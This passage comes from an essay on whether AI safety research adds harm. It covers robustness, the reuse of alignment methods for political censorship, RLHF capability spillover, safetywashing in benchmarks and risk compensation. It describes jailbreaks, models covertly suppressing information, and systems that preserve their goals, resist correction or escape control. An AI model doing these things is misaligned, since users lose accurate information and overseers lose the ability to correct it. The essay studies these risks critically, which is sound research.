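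This is sensible as a rule about what to write, since a list of every crime that faster training might assist would be long and useless. But the argument is about responsibility, whereas all three readings are about harm. Parfit's 1988 draft distinguishes between how an act turns out and what the person had reason to expect. Nobody blames Hitler's parents for having a child, because they could not have known what would follow, but the harm still happened. Similarly, if someone finds an unforeseeable bad use for a safety method, the researchers are blameless, but their research has still added harm.

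The argument therefore supports a separate claim, that authors aren't to blame for harms they could not have foreseen, rather than any of the three readings.

Even the excuse that a misuse was unforeseeable covers less safety research than one might think. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) warns, in one sentence of its ethics statement, that people could misuse such training to suppress whatever content a model's operator dislikes, harmful or not. Once similar papers have described a misuse, later authors can hardly call it unforeseeable.

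### Robustness research doesn't choose the behaviour

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse* that many alignment methods plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people with bad aims can use the methods too. However, they make an exception for robustness. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually every mental task, but they suggest that current systems may have a milder form of the same problem.

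Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people misuse an alignment method by making a model behave as they want. Robustness research aims only to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, not to change what the model does. If it succeeded well enough, it could also stop people from misusing models through deceptive prompts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore conclude that there may be "no correspondingly direct causal paths" from this research to a misuse catastrophe.

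This is the best argument for exempting a whole branch of safety research. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges the argument's main weakness, which is that nobody can redirect a perfectly robust system, so robustness may indirectly raise the risk from misaligned AI "if the goals or behaviors are initially chosen badly".

Robustness could make an AI system's mistakes harder for users to correct. Suppose a benefits agency's assistant has wrongly learned that widowers can't claim a certain payment. A fragile model might back down when a claimant quotes the regulation, but a robust one would keep giving widowers the same wrong answer, however well they argued. The agency can retrain the assistant once somebody notices, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that a little further training can override the behaviour that current methods instil. Their footnote concerns the more serious case of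 a system that would also resist the agency's attempts to correct it.

Researchers have treated goal stability, the hypothesised tendency of AI systems to preserve their own goals, as a danger because it could help bring about an AI takeover. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that it may also make some kinds of misuse harder.

There is also the practical difficulty that developers cannot always stabilise a language model's behaviour without choosing it. In adversarial training, they expose a model to attacks and train it to behave properly despite them, so they first have to decide what proper behaviour is. A paper on robust refusals therefore has to consider who picks the forbidden topics. It also warns that greater robustness might make people overconfident about a model's safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognise the danger of a false impression of safety, but set it aside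 to concentrate on more direct routes to misuse.

The argument supports the claim that robustness research adds no new kind of harm, at least where the research doesn't affect which behaviour is chosen. It also gives a good reason to expect less of one existing harm, misuse through deceptive prompts. But it gives no good reason to expect less harm from overconfidence or from mistakes that become harder to correct, so it again fails to show that the research doesn't increase existing harms. Robustness research may well reduce harm on balance, but that depends on how good the behaviour was in the first place.

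### The good outweighs the harm

Models without good safeguards do serious harm, or soon could. Safety research prevents some of that harm, and its side effects are smaller than the harm it prevents, so the world is safer with the research than without it.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that a sufficiently powerful "jailbroken" model, one whose safeguards someone has bypassed, could have catastrophic consequences in the wrong hands or outside human control. The impact statement mentions no harm from the research itself, so readers learn about only one side of the question.

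*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to make a model's output safer, but acknowledges that someone could reverse any alignment method, including this one, to make a model more toxic. It also includes the hope that the work will improve online interactions. The acknowledgment appears under a question about safeguards for releasing risky models or data, although the answer given is "NA".

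People who argue that the benefits of safety work outweigh its harms accept that it adds some harm. They are defending only the claim that it does no more harm than good, which needs different evidence from the claim that it adds none.

The right claim to defend may well be that safety work does more good than harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods could be worth using even if they inevitably made misuse more likely, depending on how much they changed the risks of misalignment and misuse. That judgment requires estimates of both changes. The usual list of harms, from Weidinger and colleagues, isn't enough to make them because it expressly leaves out the benefits of language models and a full analysis of costs and benefits.

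The largest possible benefits are the hardest to estimate. If a method lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in a million, it saves one life a year in expectation. That could justify a very large number of wasted minutes. However, testing a model on a few thousand prompts will measure over-refusal quite well but cannot detect a one-in-a-million change in the chance of disaster. Authors may therefore have good evidence of the minor harm and only a plausible story about the major benefit. The story could still be true, and I don't expect better evidence before a disaster, but the statement should not present it as a measurement.

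### Where the claim is nearly right

The no-added-harm claim is most plausible for research that neither changes a model's behaviour nor stops anyone from using it.

A good example is a proof of a robustness bound, which shows that a system's output stays the same as long as changes to the input stay within a limit. For a spam filter, the proof might show that altering two words or fewer in a particular email can't change the verdict. The proof doesn't make the filter stricter or give anyone a new way to control what it blocks.

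The theorem could still cause harm in two ways. Attackers learn from it to alter at least three words, though they might have learned the same from a few minutes of trial and error. A salesman could also present it as covering every possible attack. Both harms are real but small, and the second depends on someone misdescribing the result.

Measurement research can come equally close to adding no harm. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) examines how further training changes a finished model's toxic output, and advises people not to rely on toxicity results from before that training. On whether it releases any data or models with a high risk of misuse, the paper states, "We do not believe such risks exist for this paper." This is easy to believe, because the study mainly warns people against trusting outdated test results.

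A method for detecting a model's errors is a slightly harder case. It might put a warning beside answers that are probably wrong. Unlike a refusal, a warning still lets the user see the answer, so with a false alarm the user loses only the time needed to check. But users may stop checking answers that have no warning.

If a model gives 100 wrong answers and the detector flags 80, users who check every flagged answer and nothing else will miss 20 errors. For careless users who previously caught only 30 of the 100, the detector cuts missed errors from 70 to 20, but for careful users who caught 90, it doubles them from 10 to 20. Careless users are probably the more realistic assumption for most chatbots. In a hospital pharmacy, where staff are supposed to check everything, it would be worth finding out how many errors they already catch before switching the detector on.

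## The case that safety methods serve whoever controls them

The arguments above mostly leave out who will use a safety method, and for what. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, ICML 2026) centres on that question. An alignment method does not determine whose intentions a model will follow or whether those intentions are good. The same refusal training can serve a safety team or a censor, so researchers who make it more reliable help both.

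The harm could be censorship, which withholds information, or manipulation, which distorts it, for instance when a chatbot presents one party's side of every dispute as the settled view. Ball and Hackemann expect both mainly from governments, which can compel companies by law, and from the companies that train large models and control them directly.

Every safeguard withholds something, so Ball and Hackemann need to distinguish misuse from ordinary moderation. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. The first test covers a government that hides a massacre. The second is broader than it looks, since it would probably also cover a search company whose assistant quietly favours the company's own products.

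China's rules for chatbots show how easily the same methods can serve both safety and political censorship. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 safety risks. Some would be on any safety team's list, such as gender discrimination, invasion of privacy and the promotion of terrorism. Others are political, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Companies are supposed to handle all of them with much the same filters, training and tests. A better way to filter terrorist propaganda is probably also a better way to filter political dissent, since the second filter may need only different examples.

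AI services in China must register with the government before their public launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 services registered by November 2025. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard for these services, doubts that officials can enforce its more stringent parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

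Ball and Hackemann examine three stages at which a developer can control a model's output. The ratings below are their own judgements, not measurements. (A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it responds.)

| | Filtering of training data | Training on preferences or written rules | Controls at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights | The running service |
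| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

### Filtering the training data

Before developers train a model, they collect an enormous amount of text and remove some of it, such as duplicates, personal details and pornography. They may do this with a list of banned words or websites, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), or both. A word list can remove pages that name a particular protest, while a good classifier can remove an idea, such as criticism of one-party rule, however the writer phrases it. Ball and Hackemann think better language models are making such classifiers easier to build, and cite 2025 work at Anthropic on filtering training data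 for safety.

Few organisations can censor a model this way, because it requires training the model again from scratch. But it is more thorough than any other method. A model whose training data never mentioned an event can't describe it unless somebody supplies the information later, through further training or in the user's question.

Under the Chinese standard, companies must sample every data source before they collect from it and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then filter what they collect. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies removed problematic material from their data and compiled lists of politically sensitive keywords. They also cite *The Wall Street Journal* on a "mainstream values corpus", a set of approved training text from the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*.

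Chinese censorship also affects models made elsewhere. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* presents a classifier that distinguishes sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports evidence of censorship bias in every model tested. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study that traced the influence of China's media through CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. The study found more than three million Chinese-language documents in it. As Fortune points out, the evidence doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

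Ball and Hackemann include this spillover in their case, but it is weak evidence against safety research. The Chinese government controlled newspapers and websites, and foreign developers then trained their models on what was left. That could have happened even if nobody had published a paper on alignment.

### Training on preferences or written rules

After initial training, developers teach a model how to behave. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. A censor can use the same process by hiring sympathetic raters and telling them to prefer evasive answers on certain subjects.

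Newer methods replace many of those ratings with a document. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles. A model then uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model also supplies the preferences for the next round of training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Ball and Hackemann observe that these methods make policy easier to change. The developer edits the document and retrains the model instead of recruiting and briefing new raters.

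In a passage that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who developed Constitutional AI, acknowledged that their method lowers the barrier to training models "that behave in ways their creators intend", and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". They acknowledged this despite having good reason to present their method well. But this is a judgement rather than a measurement, so it doesn't tell us how much easier the method makes such training.

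Companies that own a model can use these techniques, and so can anyone with enough computing power if the weights are public. The change affects every copy of the new model, but it is shallower than a gap in the training data. Further training can undo it, and users can sometimes get around it with a cleverly worded prompt.

According to Ball and Hackemann, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that China's internet regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe. Companies also needed 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

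The Chinese standard's numbers are much smaller than the newspaper's. Its appendix on test methods calls for at least 2,000 test questions, at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords. These are minimums from a later document, so the newspaper's figures may accurately describe what officials asked of companies in 2024. The official text is the safer source for the current rules.

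The Chinese government also tests models for over-refusal. Companies must keep at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, culture, history and national heroes. To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on the forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on the permitted list.

Research that reduces over-refusal benefits Chinese users as well, but it also makes censorship harder to notice. Users know that something is missing when a chatbot won't discuss modern Chinese history at all, but they may not notice if it discusses the subject fluently and leaves out one event.

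### Controls at the time of use

The easiest controls to apply don't change the model itself. A company can put hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before each user's message, or filter questions and answers. Anyone who runs the service can edit a system prompt in minutes, and its effect disappears when the company removes it because the model's underlying knowledge hasn't changed. Ball and Hackemann warn that this flexibility also suits a company that wants to adapt quickly when outsiders start asking questions.

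Ball and Hackemann's main example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the chatbot's tone soon shifted. Grok also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Citing *The New York Times*, they write that the shifts apparently came from changes to the system prompt.

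They present the South African episode as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's politics. However, according to the headline of the *Times* article they cite, an employee's change was to blame, so the episode is better evidence of how easily one person can alter a chatbot than of what Musk ordered. A later instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok to praise Hitler and dispute the death toll of the Holocaust, among other things. Whoever wrote that instruction could change Grok's behavior quickly and easily, but not precisely.

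A system prompt is just text, and inventing it didn't require safety research. But it works because developers have already trained the model to follow instructions, often with the preference methods described above. Alignment research is therefore partly responsible for how well a censor's system prompt works, even if the censor has never read any of that research.

*Financial Times* journalists, cited by Ball and Hackemann, watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume that a filter caught the finished answer. The Chinese standard also has companies screen what users type and suspend the service for people who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

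### How much censorship researchers have measured

For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and to five models, including GPT-4o, that came from American companies or were based on those companies' models. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

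According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the others 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions that Pan and Xu also analysed, so weaker technology and different target markets can't fully explain it.

Censorship is harder to detect when a model doesn't openly refuse to answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives censored material, and checked whether words from the topic appeared in the reasoning and in the answer.

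| Result for DeepSeek-R1, February–March 2025 | Sensitive topics (646) | Comparison topics (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or empty reply | 12 (1.9%) | 0 |
| Topic words in the reasoning but none in the answer | 72 (11.1%) | 0 |

An answer can discuss a subject without naming it, so the 72 may include a few false alarms, although the example that Qiu and colleagues reproduce is plainly off topic. The comparison topics are also a weak control, because there were only 20 and none concerned China. But 37 of the 646 topics were Chinese topics in technology, science, the environment or rural affairs, and the model showed neither kind of suppression on them, so it evidently had no general difficulty with questions about China.

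Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 would have given without interference. Words such as "transparency" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. This part of the study is less convincing, because some of the difference is probably just style. In questions about particular events, "transparency" was missing from R1's answer in 52 cases, but the politically harmless word "dimension" was missing in 87.

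*R1dacted* (2025) started with 10,030 prompts that R1 was known to censor. V3, which had contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of them. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from something the two models didn't share. But the prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would have looked less censored on them, and 13% is not V3's general rate of censorship.

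Similar patterns appear outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often models refused questions about political figures. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Not every refusal indicates censorship, however. Some were only replies that the model had no information about who the politician was, and Google's Gemini refused unusually often because of its general safety filters.

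Together, the studies leave little doubt that some models censor political information, although all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. They give much weaker evidence about which methods are responsible. Qiu and colleagues could not tell whether the suppression came from DeepSeek's training data, its later training or a filter on its answers. Identifying the source would not by itself connect DeepSeek's method to published safety research.

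### Why alignment makes deliberate misuse possible

Ball and Hackemann begin with political control, but their reasoning also applies to other kinds of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue more broadly that alignment makes an AI system "predictable and useful", which is what someone with a harmful plan needs it to be. If a system pursues its own goals or ignores half its instructions, nobody can rely on it for a plan with many steps, whether the plan is to cure a disease or to take over a country.

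Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, whose main concern is artificial general intelligence, see two routes by which alignment could increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Developers train models to be helpful and honest, which also makes them better sources of dangerous information for users who want to misuse them. Developers also train models to be harmless to counter this, but users keep finding ways around that training. A model with no training in helpfulness or honesty would be less dangerous in this respect, even without any training in harmlessness.

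The people who build an AI system can misuse alignment methods to give it whatever goals they like, and can overwrite good goals it was given earlier. A government could force them to do this. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads weights that a company has published, can do much the same.

Designers have more options than users because techniques differ in the access they need. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to get past its restrictions. Retraining it on new preferences requires at least a service that permits further training. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more or less honest, requires access to the model's internals.

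A case from chemistry shows that a safety measure can be directly reversed. Urbina and colleagues (2022), whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite, took a drug-discovery model that was meant to avoid toxic compounds and had it propose them instead. A system needs some way to recognise poisons in order to avoid them, and that same ability can be used to find them. This was not a language model, and proposing a compound is a long way from making one. The case also doesn't show how often people will attempt such a reversal or how much harm would follow.

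#### A tradeoff, but not a logical necessity

In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger follows from the meaning of alignment. He reasoned that completely aligned AI does whatever its operators want, so it will help them dominate everyone else if they want to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the danger seriously but reject his argument.

The first concerns whose goals count. If developers aligned a system with the interests of every being that matters morally, and not just those of its operators, there would be no outsiders for the operators to exploit with it. This may be extraordinarily hard to achieve, but it is logically possible, and one possible exception is enough to refute an argument from definitions.

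Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might follow human goals closely enough not to seize power, but not closely enough to carry out a dictator's long, complicated plan. It might instead be obedient enough to help with a single terrible act and still be likely to escape human control later.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system matches people's present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it also keeps up when those goals change. Someone who wants to misuse AI over several years will change plans along the way and so needs dynamic alignment. Current methods have features of both, since they train models on a fixed set of preferences but also teach them to follow new instructions.

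Each method therefore needs its own research to determine whether it raises the risk of misuse, and the answer may depend on who has access to it and what law applies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, while robustness research may be an exception (see the previous section). They call the whole matter "necessarily speculative". The evidence on political censorship is firmer because it concerns systems that people already use.

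### Replies to the argument

A government that wants to censor AI has cruder methods than alignment. It can ban foreign models, as China has done, and block the websites that offer them. Ball and Hackemann discuss this objection themselves. Censorship doesn't depend on alignment research, but a ban also prevents people from using the models for useful work. Officials who want engineers and accountants to use chatbots in their jobs, but not to discuss certain subjects with them, need a more selective method.

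Legal protection against the misuse of alignment methods varies by country, and it is weakest where governments have the strongest motive to misuse them. Ball and Hackemann point out that in the European Union, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act restrict manipulation and discrimination, and independent courts can enforce them. In the United States, the Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but the same right to free speech might protect a company that slants its own model. In an authoritarian country, the law may itself require censorship.

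The strongest reply is that unaligned models do harm too. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of suicides after conversations with chatbots, and the help that models without safeguards could give criminals and terrorists. They expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with less supervision. For these reasons they don't want alignment research to stop, and neither do Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. Anyone who makes this reply, or the earlier argument that the good outweighs the harm, concedes that the research adds some harm.

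Ball and Hackemann also describe a libertarian view on which alignment research should stop. Adults can type a radical pamphlet in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check it. Libertarians may even welcome jailbreaks as "freedom insurance". A jailbreak could let someone in a repressive country reach forbidden information, much as a virtual private network gets them past a national firewall.

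This is a problem for robustness research even if one rejects the libertarian conclusion. A method that blocks every jailbreak, whatever the user's purpose, will stop the fraudster who wants a convincing fake invoice, and it may also stop the student in Beijing who wants to read about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Whether this matters much depends on how many people use jailbreaks to get around censorship, and Ball and Hackemann give no figures.

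Both papers recommend that researchers discuss dual use in their publications, and both propose changes to the research itself. Ball and Hackemann want tests of political suppression that outsiders can run without a company's cooperation, and enough competition that users can leave a censored model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over a system's behaviour.

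### What would show that a method made the difference

To show that a safety method added to censorship, researchers would have to show that the censor used it to achieve something that simpler tools could not have achieved with similar resources. Finding a censored chatbot would not be enough.

There is some reason to expect a difference, because censors have long used keywords to remove posts and search results that already exist, whereas a language model writes something new each time. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an assessment of an earlier generation of models, stresses this unpredictability. It also concludes that Chinese companies had managed to restrict their models' output without ruining answers to open-ended questions. A crude word filter would struggle to restrict output without ruining those answers.

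Researchers could base an experiment on the two pass marks in the Chinese standard. They would take one unrestricted model and impose the same political rules on it in several ways, from a keyword list to the newest alignment method. They would then ask each version 300 forbidden and 300 permitted questions. To pass, a version must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The results in this table are invented.

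| Tool | Forbidden questions refused (of 300) | Permitted questions refused (of 300) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long keyword list | 288 | 110 | Fails |
| Short keyword list | 170 | 15 | Fails |
| Simple classifier | 286 | 14 | Passes |
| New alignment method | 294 | 6 | Passes |

The fair comparison for the new method is with the best tool the censor already had, which in this example is the simple classifier. The method catches eight more forbidden questions than the classifier and lets through eight more permitted ones, so it would add only a little, although it would look like a breakthrough compared with keywords. If the classifier had failed badly, the case against the method would be much stronger. The researchers should also rephrase the forbidden questions and record what each tool costs, since a method that halves the price of censorship could spread it to governments that couldn't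 previously afford it.

For models with public weights, researchers can also find out where censorship comes from. They can run the model on their own computers, without the company's filters or hidden instructions. If the censorship disappears, those filters or instructions were causing it. If it remains, researchers can compare the finished model with a version from before preference training, where the company has released one. If the earlier version discusses a protest freely and the finished model avoids it, the cause is probably the preference training. If neither version can describe the protest, the cause is probably the data they were trained on.

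Researchers would still need evidence connecting the censor to the published method, such as a company's technical report that names the method or a change in a model's behaviour soon after the method appeared. Many Chinese companies also have excellent researchers who might soon have developed the same method themselves, so the paper may be responsible only for a head start, as in the 180-day example above.

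Manipulation may be a better place to look for added harm than censorship. A keyword list can block an answer, but it can't replace it with a persuasive defence of the government. People can write one, but they can't tailor it to millions of private conversations a day. If alignment methods let a government do that reliably, they would give it an ability it didn't have before. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model to defend the same policy, one with older methods and one with a new method, and measure how far each changes the opinions of volunteers who know they are in a persuasion study.

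## The case that safety work speeds up capability and deployment

Deliberate misuse requires someone with bad aims and, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, an AI system aligned enough to carry them out. But safety research can also add harm when everyone means well. A method developed for safety may make models more useful, so that companies build and sell more powerful ones sooner (capability spillover). People may also use a safer system more widely or more boldly, which economists call risk compensation, or trust a safeguard to do more than it does (false assurance).

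### How a safety method made chatbots useful

The standard example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI because he thought the simplest plausible plans for alignment involved people judging what AI systems do. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on such expensive human judgements. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and a follow-up paper made the method look ready to use in products.

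*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at doing what people asked, though it had no more knowledge than the larger one. InstructGPT also made fewer false statements and produced less toxic text, so the same training improved both safety and usefulness.

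In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later. Christiano's post appeared around that time, and commenters argued at length about how much of this success was due to RLHF.

One commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that it mattered more than RLHF that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use, and that the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He expected that OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good example dialogues.

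OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. Christiano considered the difference between the models real but modest. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so RLHF may not account for all of the difference. The commenter pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on someone else's guess.

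The two sides' estimates were closer than they first seemed. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. Christiano accepted an effect of that size. He guessed that the $10 billion might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, and that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The commenter thought the $10 billion would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. That would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten. All of these figures are guesses, and Christiano was defending his own work.

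#### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and expected that Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The commenter answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, so he wasn't a good example of what people with no interest in safety would have done.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have done it anyway, and did net harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both conclusions, and his logic is right. He wrote that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the total negative.

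He also argued that avoiding RLHF would only have caused trouble later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change when they discovered what it could do. This assumes that the discovery would have come anyway and that nobody would have used the extra time well. A commenter rightly suggested that it would be better not to rush ahead at all, though that is hard to arrange.

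RLHF therefore shows that safety work can make models much more useful. It is far less certain how much sooner RLHF brought powerful AI, and the participants themselves estimate the difference in weeks.

### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the tests that researchers use to measure AI safety. If a test mostly rewards general ability, a company can raise its "safety" score just by building a stronger model. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety advances.

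Ren and colleagues gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. For each safety test, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by safety and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0% means there is no consistent relation.

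The tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly measures much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people or AI judges like the answers | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 79%, 62% |
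| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI | GPQA, QuALITY | 78%, 89% |
| Robustness to misleading or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 82%, 66%, 46% |
| Social bias | Three tests | −37% to 33% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −43% to −28% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
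| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −88% to −81% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. Two formulas for the same property could give very different results. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20% correlation.

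This is good evidence that some safety scores are misleading, but it isn't direct evidence of capability spillover. Stronger models do better on ANLI, but a method that raises a model's ANLI score won't necessarily make it better at anything else. To measure spillover, researchers would have to test a model's general abilities before and after applying the method. The weaker correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, two unrelated scores would have a correlation above about 39% or below about -39% roughly one time in 20, so the true correlations for jailbreaks may be close to zero.

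Even so, the lower half of the table supports the reply that some safety work has little spillover. Making a model larger doesn't seem to make it more resistant to jailbreaks, so progress on that problem probably needs dedicated research. Ren and colleagues also cite methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily improving their general abilities. The last row is evidence against relying on capability gains to make models safer, since stronger models have more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

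Later studies used newer models and different tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models tend to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much such results can depend on the choice of models. The correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment was −0.45 among its original 21 models but 0.07 among 19 newer ones. For all 40 it was −0.16, with a margin of error too wide to show that the relation had weakened.

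Some safeguards make models less useful rather than more. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested whether models adapt their answers to users for whom a usually harmless reply could be dangerous. The models that adapted best tended to be less helpful. Such a safeguard is unlikely to speed up AI by making it more useful, but it may do so by making companies more willing to release their models.

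### Risk compensation

Suppose a safeguard halves the risk of each use of an AI system, and people then use the system three times as much. The total risk is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. In general, total risk rises if use grows by a larger factor than the risk per use falls.

Suppose an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in two of every million conversations, which makes 200 cases a month at 100 million conversations. A safeguard halves the rate, but use grows to 300 million conversations a month, so there are now 300 cases. Whether the safeguard caused the increase depends on how much use would have grown without it. If use would have reached 250 million conversations anyway, there would have been 500 cases without the safeguard, so it prevented 200. If use would have stayed at 100 million, the safeguard added 100 cases. Even then, it could have done more good than harm,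 because it also led to 200 million more conversations, many of them presumably useful.

Economists have studied the effect in other fields. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. It also argues that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes altogether. But once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight.

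#### One company on its own

The essay also sets out a simple mathematical model. Outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, and an AI company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The chance that this doesn't end in catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls as capability rises and grows with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the company gains *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

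e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The company's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. Once *S* exceeds *k*, each extra unit of safety work leads the company to deploy one more unit of capability.

In the table, *k* is 1. The last two columns add a ceiling of 3, beyond which the company would gain nothing from more capability even if it were perfectly safe.

| Safety work | Capability, no ceiling | Chance of no catastrophe | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Chance of no catastrophe |
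|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
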